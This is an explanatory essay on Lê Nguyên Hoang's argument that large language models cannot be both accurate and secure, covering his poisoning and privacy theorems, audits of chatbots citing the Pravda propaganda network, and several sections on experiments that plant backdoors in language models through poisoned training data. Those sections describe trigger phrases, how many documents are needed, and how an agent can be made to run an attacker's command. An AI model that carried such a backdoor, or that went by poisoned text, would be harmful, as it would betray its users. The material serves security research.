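# Lê Nguyên Hoang's criticism of large language models and the generative AI industry

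## Hoang's work and his first reactions to ChatGPT

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician, AI security researcher and science communicator who addresses the public mainly in French. Since before the release of ChatGPT, he has argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are insecure because of the way developers build them. He also argues that they serve disinformation, and that nobody should accept the safety claims of the companies selling them without evidence. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022), which Hoang wrote with seven co-authors, is the fullest written version of this case.

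Hoang studied at École Polytechnique, near Paris, and earned his doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal. He then held postdoctoral positions at MIT and at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. After several years of science communication, business and non-profit work, he returned to academia in 2026 as an assistant professor at Télécom Paris, a French engineering school.

He is best known for Science4All, a YouTube channel that explains mathematics and science. It has more than 220,000 subscribers, according to the online magazine Polytechnique Insights. When ChatGPT appeared, he was also running Calicarpa, a cybersecurity company, and Tournesol, a non-profit that he co-founded. On Tournesol's website, people compare pairs of videos and judge which one more deserves an audience, and an algorithm turns the comparisons into recommendations. Tournesol aims to recommend what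 people endorse on reflection, which may differ from what keeps them watching.

Tournesol is the constructive side of Hoang's criticism. In the 2022 text of their paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that a safe model would first require work to settle which texts are worth repeating, and they cite Tournesol as a proposal for doing this. Hoang therefore has a stake in the argument. Three of the eight authors, including Hoang, also list Calicarpa, a security business, as an affiliation. These interests don't affect whether the mathematics is correct, but they are relevant when the authors discuss remedies.

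Hoang had already worked with the paper's first author, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. In 2019 the two published *Le Fabuleux Chantier* ("the fabulous construction site"), a book for general readers about making artificial intelligence "robustly beneficial", in the words of its subtitle.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the function scores every token that might come next. ChatGPT has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, according to slides from INRAE, France's agricultural research institute, so each prediction consists of 100,277 scores. The training program compares those scores with the token that actually came next in the original text and calculates the size of the error, called the loss. It then computes the gradient,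 a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. It repeats this over a body of text that INRAE puts at more than 45 trillion tokens, or about 450,000 years of reading at twelve hours a day.

This procedure does not test whether a sentence is true. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "vaccines are", which different people would finish differently. The loss is low when the model gives high scores to the endings that people actually wrote, including false endings that many people wrote.

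The program averages the gradients from many passages before each step, so everyone whose writing is in the data slightly affects the result. Anyone who plants misleading or harmful text there to change what the model does affects the same average. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and the paper's main argument is about how far anyone can protect such an average from it.

Much of the training text comes from people whom no developer has vetted. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model (2022), web pages 27 percent, books 13 percent and Wikipedia 4 percent. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that unvetted text is appealing because there is so much more of it. A hundred million books of 100,000 words each contain ten trillion words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce about a hundred times as much in a decade.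 They don't consider books clean data either, pointing out that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental illness until the 1980s.

After this process, a model continues whatever text it is given. If asked a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To make a chatbot, a company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically example conversations and human ratings of answers. The company also places its own instructions before whatever the user types. The paper calls these instructions a pre-prompt, though most people now call them a system prompt. Both steps add to the first stage without replacing it. Today's chatbots can also search the web, which brings in outside text when they answer.

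### The paper of September 2022

Hoang and his co-authors posted the first version of their paper in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That version had seven authors and a different title, *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models*. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label computer security researchers use for surveys of their field, and a foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many uses. Their central claim was already that a model trained on data as varied as human language cannot be both highly accurate and secure, and they were already calling for a moratorium.

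The text may be much older than its posting date. In a footnote, the authors complain that Google's approval system had "long" held the paper up because one of them had a second affiliation. They give no dates and don't report Google's reasons, so the footnote is weak evidence about the company, but it is better evidence that a draft existed well before the autumn of 2022.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT's release, so they took their examples from the conversational systems of the day. They discussed Siri, Alexa, Facebook's Blender Bot 2.0, which kept learning after its release, and Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot with a reported 660 million users in China. Some of these fit the argument only loosely, because the Siri and Alexa of 2022 were largely assemblies of narrower programs. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues were right to predict that larger models might bring "a much more widespread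 use of conversational algorithms".

El-Mhamdi and colleagues thought the most insidious collector of language data might be the smart keyboard on a phone, which learns from what its owner types to suggest the next word. In 2018 Google researchers trained such keyboards at commercial scale using federated learning, in which phones keep the text and send gradients to a central server. Many engineers describe this as privacy-preserving, a belief El-Mhamdi and colleagues called dangerous misinformation. They reasoned that if the finished model fits its training data closely enough to have memorized it, it hardly matters that the raw text never left the phone. Encrypted messaging applications such as WhatsApp don't solve the problem, because the keyboard handles the words before the application encrypts them. The passage describes a possible leak and cites no case of one from a keyboard, but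 it shows that Hoang was already thinking about private messages as training data when reporters began asking him about ChatGPT.

### January 2023: the remarks in *Aujourd'hui en France*

On 16 January 2023 the daily *Aujourd'hui en France* devoted its front page and two inside pages to ChatGPT. Licata Caruso and Berrod (2023) quoted four outside experts, including Hoang, in *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT* ("what lies behind ChatGPT").

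Hoang said that ChatGPT is a very effective tool for producing text, especially for someone who does not care much whether the information is reliable. He also said that if more and more people use ChatGPT in their work, for instance to write e-mails, OpenAI will be able to collect personal data on them.

The most enthusiastic person in the article was Stéphane Roder, head of AI Builders, a consultancy that advises large French companies. He called ChatGPT a true software revolution and compared it to the arrival of the car or the computer. He said no earlier chatbot had reached this level or been trained to handle every subject. But he was cautious about business use. He said that nobody had yet trained the system for a particular industry, that legal and intellectual property questions stood in the way, and that companies would need at least two years to put it to use.

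Félix Aimé, a researcher at the security company Sekoia.io, thought ChatGPT could help criminals write malicious code faster and compose phishing e-mails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) without spelling mistakes. He thought it could also save defenders hours of reading code, and he had used it extensively to look for bugs.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor of computer science at Sorbonne University, also raised concerns about reliability. He warned that false news would spread if readers came to assume that everything ChatGPT produces is true. Hoang's remark was about the writers who gain most from a machine that produces fluent text easily, namely those who never cared about accuracy. His later argument about propaganda starts from the same idea.

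Licata Caruso and Berrod observe that Wikipedia was once called unreliable too. It later became a standard reference, so the comparison is a fair argument against treating unreliability as disqualifying. But Wikipedia improved because its pages are public and cite their sources, and editors can correct them for everyone at once. In January 2023, a ChatGPT answer reached one reader, usually without sources, and came from a system whose training text stopped in 2021.

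Hoang's point about data is harder to dispute, partly because it is modest. He predicted that once people used ChatGPT regularly at work, they would routinely send confidential material to OpenAI. A person who asks a chatbot on a company's servers to draft an e-mail has to tell it what the e-mail is about. Hoang did not discuss whether the company then keeps the message or trains a later model on it, which depends on its terms and the user's settings. The argument about keyboards applies here too, though a different company collects the data, and chatbots are worse in one respect because users paste in whole documents.

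His tone in the newspaper was much milder than in the paper he had put his name to about four months earlier, which described the whole class of models as "bound to be dangerous". The article presented him as a security specialist with two practical reservations, and did not mention the impossibility claim, the moratorium or data poisoning.

### The revision of May 2023 and later work

The second version of the paper came out in May 2023 with an eighth author and its current title. "Security" in the old title became "safety", and "very large foundation models" became "large AI models". In the paper, this term means very large models trained on huge datasets, of which language models are the best-known kind. The new version added ChatGPT and its first competitors, Microsoft's New Bing and Google's Bard. It also listed GPT-4 among the milestones in the race to build larger models, with an unknown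 number of parameters because OpenAI had not disclosed it.

In 2022, Hoang and his co-authors grouped the industry's repairs under the heading "alchemical fixes". The name came from a December 2017 talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it works but its practitioners cannot say why. The fixes they listed were testing by hand, patching individual faults, fine-tuning, and teaching models which messages are sensitive. In 2023 they updated the list to hard-coded rules, fine-tuning and pre-prompting, which companies were using to control chatbots. In both years they concluded that none of the methods, at least in their current form, came close to a guarantee.

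The proposed moratorium became narrower. The 2022 text called for a halt to the large-scale "development, deployment and commercialization" of foundation models. The introduction to the 2023 text refers to "premature and rushed" deployment and commercialization, and leaves out development.

The core of the argument did not change through all this. It predates ChatGPT, so nobody can fairly dismiss it as a reaction to the excitement over the chatbot. But Hoang and his co-authors derived it from theorems about averaging and from the kind of data that developers use, not from studying ChatGPT, so judging how well it describes a particular chatbot requires separate evidence.

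Hoang has continued the criticism in French videos and threads as well as in print. On 21 March 2024, the Paris publisher Tallandier released Hoang and Fourquet (2024), *La dictature des algorithmes* ("the dictatorship of algorithms"), a 368-page book that Hoang wrote with Jean-Lou Fourquet. The publisher's summary presents it as a book about recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts and videos people see. According to the publisher, multinationals and authoritarian states control these programs and tune them to hold attention for profit, which results in isolation, compulsive use, harassment, polarization and information warfare. The publisher also says the book offers a more democratic way to design such systems. The summary does not mention generative AI, so the book bears on Hoang's view of language models mainly through its criticism of who controls influential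 algorithms and what they gain from them.

By 2026 Hoang's two lines of work had merged. At Télécom Paris he studies how far malicious actors can poison recommendation systems and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. He teaches the security weaknesses of AI, including data poisoning and leaks of private information, and known ways to reduce them. He has also co-written another book, *Demain l'IA aux commandes* ("tomorrow, AI in command"), and sits on the AI ethics committee of the telecommunications company Orange. Poisoning is a more serious concern with agents than with chatbots, because a manipulated agent may act on a bad answer before anyone reads it.

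## The argument that large models cannot be both accurate and secure

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that better engineering will not remove the conflict between accuracy and security. They describe the data that accurate models need, then apply theorems about averaging to it. Several of these theorems come from earlier work in statistics.

### The data that accurate models need

An accurate large model needs far more training text than anyone has vetted, so developers turn to sources like the social media conversations in the training data of Google's PaLM. English Wikipedia has only about 4 billion words, and a billion people typing 300 words a day each would write that many in about twenty minutes.

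El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that accurate models also memorize, citing experiments in which models did best when they were large enough to fit their training data completely. In an argument in the style of Alan Turing, they start from the human brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses. If conversation uses only 1 percent of them, a program that converses as well needs about 10¹³ parameters. They admit that this is an oversimplification. Size matters to the rest of the argument because models learn from gradients, which are lists of numbers with one entry per parameter. The length of the list is its dimension, so a model with a trillion parameters learns from gradients of dimension one trillion.

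Finally, the people who write the text disagree, which the paper calls heterogeneity. Collecting more text from people who finish "vaccines are" in different ways will not resolve their disagreement. Even people who agree look different in the data, because each of them writes far too little to determine trillions of parameters. This variety makes a poisoner's malicious contributions hard to distinguish from honest ones, which already differ widely.

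El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that known methods can protect training from poisoners if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. The impossibility therefore depends on differences between users' data, and model size alone would not produce it.

### From training to averaging

Each training step averages gradients, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat secure training as at least as hard as secure averaging. In their simplest case, each user supplies one point, and the model only has to find the position with the smallest total squared distance to those points, which is their average. A method that could learn anything securely could therefore also average securely, so if secure averaging is impossible, such a method is impossible too.

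This rules out a method that works for every learning problem, but language modelling may be easier than the hardest ones. The averaging theorems also assume that a poisoner can submit any vector, while someone who posts text online can only cause gradients that some text produces. In 2022 Hoang and three colleagues proved that the two kinds of attack do about equal harm in linear and logistic regression, which are simple models that add up weighted inputs. Their proof requires a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, which neural networks don't have.

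### The poisoning bound

The theorem about poisoning is easy to check on a small case. Ten users each send one number to a program that averages the numbers. Two of the users are poisoners, and the program's inputs include this count but not the poisoners' identities. Eight of the numbers are −1 and two are +1.

The poisoners may have sent the two +1s, in which case every honest user sent −1 and the honest mean is −1. Or the two +1s may have come from honest users with an unusual view, while the poisoners sent two of the eight −1s. The honest numbers are then six −1s and two +1s, with a mean of −0.5. The program receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The two means are 0.5 apart, so any answer is at least 0.25 away from one of them.

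The general proof follows the same steps, with variables in place of numbers. There are N users, of whom f are poisoners, and no vector is longer than Δ. The two possible honest means can lie 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so in one of the two cases the error is at least fΔ/(N − f). More computing power does not help, because the data do not contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

The developer can still choose which mistake the program risks. If it answers with the median, −1, it is exactly right when the +1s are poison and wrong by 0.5 when they are sincere. This tradeoff seems to be the most persuasive part of the argument when applied to language, because a developer who throws out unusual text as suspicious also throws out honest writing about rare subjects and unpopular views.

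El-Mhamdi and colleagues then suppose that one user in a thousand is a poisoner and that the model has 10¹² parameters. If each entry in a user's vector is about 1 in size, the vector is about 10⁶ long, the square root of 10¹². The error is then about 10³, and the squared error, the figure they give, is about 10⁶.

That error of 10³ is small relative to vectors of length 10⁶. It is one part in a thousand, the same as the share of poisoners, and if spread evenly would change each entry by 0.001. This ratio does not depend on the number of parameters. The absolute error grows with the model only because El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that users' vectors get longer as models get larger. The theorem is also a worst-case result, meaning that some arrangement of the data produces an error this large, but real text may not. These objections follow from the theorem's own terms, not from a published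 rebuttal.

They aren't conclusive, though, because the poisoners choose the direction of the shift. A change of one part in a thousand may have a large effect in one direction even if it has none in most others.

### Why a small shift can still win

Two years later, Hoang argued that in models with very many parameters, honest gradients point in almost unrelated directions. They mostly cancel out, so their average is far shorter than any one of them, but poisoners can all push the model in the same direction.

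*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) made this precise for linear and logistic regression. As a defence, the training program either caps the length of every gradient or replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Even so, an honest data point contributes on average only about 1/√D of its length in a useful direction, where D is the number of parameters, while a poisonous one can contribute its full length. With H honest and P poisonous data points, the poisoners should therefore prevail once P√D is much larger than H.

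The exact condition in the theorem is D ≥ 169H²/P². Above that size, and with enough honest data, poisoners can almost always make any model they choose a resting point, where training stays once it arrives. If about 1 percent of the data is poisonous, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. In the earlier example with a trillion parameters, the same reasoning gives an expected honest average at most about 12 units long, against a shift of about 1,000, so the one part in a thousand would be decisive.

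But the theorem assumes that honest data are spread equally in all directions, which is not true of language. Hoang's experiments were also small. In one, two poisonous points among 5,002 badly damaged a linear regression, even though the program discarded the most extreme values. In others, with at most 1 percent poison, simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing first improved and then got much worse as he added parameters. He inserted malicious gradients directly, which gives an attacker more power than posting content does.

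Hoang called his results "far from conclusive" and wrote that neural networks, where he expected the danger to begin at larger sizes, remain to be analysed. He nevertheless suggested that language-processing models should not exceed billions of parameters, which extrapolates well beyond what he proved.

### Poisoning real language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, have since poisoned language models on purpose. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour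 a backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The result supports Hoang's conclusion better than it supports his theorem. Under the averaging bound, the unavoidable error is proportional to the share of poisoners, so adding clean text should dilute the attack. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so training on it doesn't change how the model responds to that phrase.

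However, it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The figure of 250 also does not apply to every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that aimed to make a model with 4 billion parameters covertly misuse software tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor worked with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000.

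Two studies from 2026 tracked the effects of poisoned data through the later stages of training, with differing results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that type commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when a file path in the user's request contained a certain company's name. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test requests, compared with 13.1 percent for a model with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer checking accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

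The dose was large, at about half a million documents. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest model fell to 10.5 percent, and it was 1.4 percent in a single run with only 2,500 documents.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to bias models' opinions instead, for example by adding claims that Boeing is better than Airbus. When 0.1 percent of the tokens were poisoned, models of every size favoured the promoted company about 19 percentage points more often. After ordinary fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The effect faded more in larger models, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. So far, a hidden command tied to a specific trigger looks more durable than a general bias,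 but all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

Random corruption is less of a worry than a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models predict clean text as the share of corrupted training text rises. The damage followed a smooth curve that depended on the model's size and training time. A developer can detect this kind of gradual decline by comparing models, but the same comparison would not reveal a backdoor.

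### Whether cleaner data would help

El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote about barely filtered data, and developers now filter heavily. Graf and colleagues estimated how much protection this gives by simulating an attacker who posts comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained them passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives the share of attempts that would reach the training data, about 0.13 percent.

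To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would thus have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. It also does not account for any protection the sites have against automated posting.

The premise about user data has weakened less than one might expect. Web crawls supply 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text, and all of the documents in two other well-known collections. Licensed text is harder to poison because its suppliers are known, but a developer who relied on it alone would face the shortage that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe. Synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written or rewritten, helps against some attacks. When Graf and colleagues used a model to rewrite poisoned pages,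 the gibberish attacks disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived, since a rewriting program is not designed to remove fluent sentences that are false.

Other defences leave the poison in the model and limit what it can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments, restricting their permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. The impossibility theorems don't apply to such measures, because the theorems concern the trained model and not the system around it. For agents, this is a real gap in the paper's case, but the measures don't help when the harmful output is a false sentence from a chatbot. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, still lists preventing the poisoning of training data in large systems as an open problem.

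### The privacy bound

A model that memorizes private text may repeat it to strangers. The usual mathematical protection is differential privacy, a guarantee that removing one person's data would barely change the trained model. More exactly, for any set of possible results, the probability that training produces one of them with the person's data included is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small number δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers obtain the guarantee by capping the length of each gradient and adding random noise to the average.

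The noise has to hide Δ, the largest contribution any one person could make, in every dimension. With d parameters and N users, the worst-case squared error is at least dΔ²/N², ignoring constants and logarithms. If Δ grows like the square root of d, this becomes d²/N², which is small only when there are far more users than parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need many trillions of contributors, far more than the world's population of about eight billion.

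The objection about scale also applies here. Relative to the length of the users' vectors, the error is about √d/N, which is small once there are far more than a million users. But if honest users' gradients mostly cancel out, an error that is small relative to each gradient can still be much larger than their average.

Google has since trained a language model with differential privacy from start to finish. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with one billion parameters and an ε of 2. The privacy guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, rather than individual people. The training collection holds 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion such sequences, so there were some thirteen protected units for every parameter. VaultGemma is therefore not a counterexample to the bound, since Google met the condition by counting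 passages instead of people.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues had already objected to guarantees that protect individual pieces of text. If someone repeats a secret five times and ε is 3, the simplest calculation allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁵, more than three million. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, the factor would be about 22,000. More precise calculations give smaller factors, but these also grow with repetition. Even a guarantee covering everything a person writes would not protect a secret that others write about, as when parents discuss a child's illness by e-mail.

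The protection seems to work in practice. Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorized text. Every Gemma model that Google had trained without the guarantee reproduced some memorized text, though the rate fell from one generation to the next. That decline counts against the premise that better models must memorize more, at least for word-for-word copying.

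VaultGemma's privacy came with a large loss of accuracy. The model scored 11.2 percent on a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, its non-private counterpart of about the same size, scored 39.8 percent. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. The researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles it had never seen, then asked it to write articles on the same subjects. On AI topics, 37.7 percent of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8 percent with weak privacy and 31.6 percent with a stricter setting. A privately trained model needed several exposures to a fact to learn it, and often made something up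 when it had not learned the fact.

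## Disinformation: what chatbots spread and what they absorb

Hoang and his co-authors argue that generative AI makes propaganda and fake accounts so cheap to produce that honest people may no longer be the majority online. They also argue that models trained on the web absorb propaganda, because propagandists spend and publish more than the people who provide good information. Either claim could be true without the other, since machine-written propaganda could mislead people even if no chatbot repeated it, and a model could absorb propaganda that people wrote.

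### Cheap propaganda and the honest majority

El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that generative AI makes it much easier to create and run fake accounts. Defences against data poisoning usually assume that poisoners are a minority, but that may soon stop being true. Under their poisoning bound, once the poisoners' share approaches half, no program can guarantee a better result than one that ignores the data and always answers zero.

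To show the scale, they cite the 6 billion fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019. That figure covers only the accounts Facebook caught, so it doesn't show how many remained or how much fake accounts posted. As a remedy, they propose "proof of personhood", a verifiable digital identifier unique to each person. That would stop one person from posing as thousands, but real people could still post machine-written propaganda under their own names.

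They also expect models to tailor propaganda. A language model adapts to a user's earlier questions, so it may present only the parts of a flawed view that appeal to that user.

The best-known reply to such fears came in 2023, when the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier called them overblown. They argued that demand and distribution limit misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already easy to write before ChatGPT, and more of them make little difference if few people want or see them.

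The Pravda network fits this argument well. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts. They put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but have few readers. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers.

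In *IA générative & mésinformation*, a 2024 report for the French Academy of Technologies, Curien, Biernat and colleagues suggest that generative AI could awaken a latent demand for fakes, which would then snowball. They also concede that researchers still know little about how exposure to disinformation changes attitudes. *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, a press release from AlphaGalileo, reports that AI-written fake news tends to cite unnamed "researchers" or "experts", which makes its claims very hard to check. But even readers who find a fake story credible may not change their vote because of it.

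Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed to disinformation. According to the policy report of MULTIDISIN, a project on multilingual disinformation, false content circulates longest where there is little moderation or fact-checking. Language models now make it cheap to produce fluent, localized disinformation in many such languages at once.

According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), OpenAI has blocked accounts linked to the Rybar network, which used ChatGPT to write material for Russian influence campaigns. However, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that hostile actors routinely use AI for more mundane work, such as translation and phishing, and think this may do more damage.

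On present evidence, the fall in the cost of producing disinformation is much better established than any effect on opinion. But the argument about demand applies better to people than to models, because the programs that collect training data can gather pages that nobody reads.

### Mute news and the politics of imitation

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for honest people to stay in the majority, because honest people also post hate speech and misinformation and neglect important subjects. They call these neglected subjects "mute news", meaning matters that get far less attention than people's safety requires. Their examples include climate change, human rights violations and the safety of large-scale algorithms. They also include COVID-19 in March 2020, an odd choice because it already led the news in much of the world.

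Some of this silence is deliberate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite research suggesting that most Chinese disinformation tries to distract the public from controversial topics. They also cite the sugar industry's support for research on the dangers of fat, which drew attention away from sugar. Such campaigns can work without false claims, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct, but a model trained on the resulting text would still inherit the imbalance.

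This is why they call imitating past data "a disputable political stand" that normalizes the status quo. A model learns to reproduce views roughly in proportion to how often people wrote them, so a developer who never thinks about those proportions has in effect accepted them.

Changing the proportions is political too, and gives power to whoever chooses the correction. That applies to Tournesol, whose judgments come from people who choose to take part. The argument shows that no training set is neutral, but not who should decide what goes into one. Curien and colleagues similarly say that language models have an editorial line, as newspapers do, but they propose something more modest, a public observatory to test popular models and publish the results.

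*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, partly by excluding domains under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model trained this way.

But choosing the data doesn't reliably determine a model's politics. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models that shared a base but were fine-tuned for different language communities, asking them about ten wartime narratives, such as the "denazification" of Ukraine. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

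### Two audits of the Pravda network

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the Pravda network publishes for AI models rather than people, a tactic the project called "LLM grooming". A month earlier, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Such boasts are weak evidence because, as Alyukov and colleagues note, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence.

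NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of answers, debunked it in 48 percent and gave no useful response in 18 percent.

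Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025, from Manchester and Bern. They entered each of 13 prompts four times per chatbot in each city. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three covered widely debunked claims, and five covered obscure claims from Pravda stories.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 | 13 |
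| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers citing a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

Chatbots cited the network at nearly the same rate in the two audits. The results differ mainly in how often chatbots endorsed what the network published, and much of that gap probably comes from differences in wording and scoring.

NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim, and they criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing the full set.

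Wording doesn't explain everything, since NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of the ten chatbots said yes. Its sample included smaller services, such as Inflection's Pi, and the companies had some weeks to react before the second audit. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal check that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both the Truth Social and the effigy claims as false.

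The 33 percent figure is therefore best read as a failure rate under pressure, and the 5 percent figure as a rate on plain questions. Neither measures how often ordinary users receive false answers, because nobody sampled their questions.

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search turns up unreliable ones. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), supports this, at least for citations. All 34 answers that cited Pravda, 28 of them from Copilot, came from five narrow prompts, and the three prompts on widely debunked claims produced none.

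But only four of the study's 21 false answers used Pravda links as support. Gemini, which never cited Pravda, supported the false claim 13.5 percent of the time, which works out to 14 of the 21. Data voids may also explain the 17 false answers that didn't rely on Pravda, if the chatbots drew on other poor sources, but the citations can't confirm this. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out fabrication by the models.

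El-Mhamdi and colleagues had described the same weakness without using the term. They cite a study in which YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. A data void can be mute news, where journalists have ignored something important, but it can also exist because the event never took place.

### Training on propaganda and finding it by search

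A chatbot may repeat propaganda because it learned it in training or because it just found it in a live search. El-Mhamdi and colleagues made their claim about training, but the audits mostly detected propaganda found through search. One chatbot supported the effigy story with a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, which is almost certainly too recent for training data. NewsGuard nevertheless attributed its results partly to propaganda saturating the training data, which it could not establish from its test.

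There is less evidence about training. Graf and colleagues showed that claims they planted themselves can get through filters and bias small models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* identifies Wikipedia as a possible route into commercial models, because contributors have steadily cited Pravda sites there and developers commonly train on it.

The evidence on search grew in 2026. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organization, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA reported that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT,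 Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary campaign. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers, 9.8 percent of English ones and 4.0 percent of Latvian ones. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. The sources did not appear more often before the vote, which suggests that ordinary search practices mattered more than a coordinated operation. The study did not measure whether the citations influenced voters.

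These results complicate both explanations of the Pravda findings. The network accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile citations, so covert grooming was a minor factor. But the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which a shortage of information cannot explain. Most came from overt Russian state media and institutions. This supports El-Mhamdi and colleagues' worry about who publishes most, at least in Russian, since most Russian-language web content comes from Russia. Their broader claim that disinformation probably attracts orders of magnitude more investment than good information is harder to accept, because they give no totals and the comparison depends heavily on whether newspapers, universities and public broadcasters count as spending on good information.

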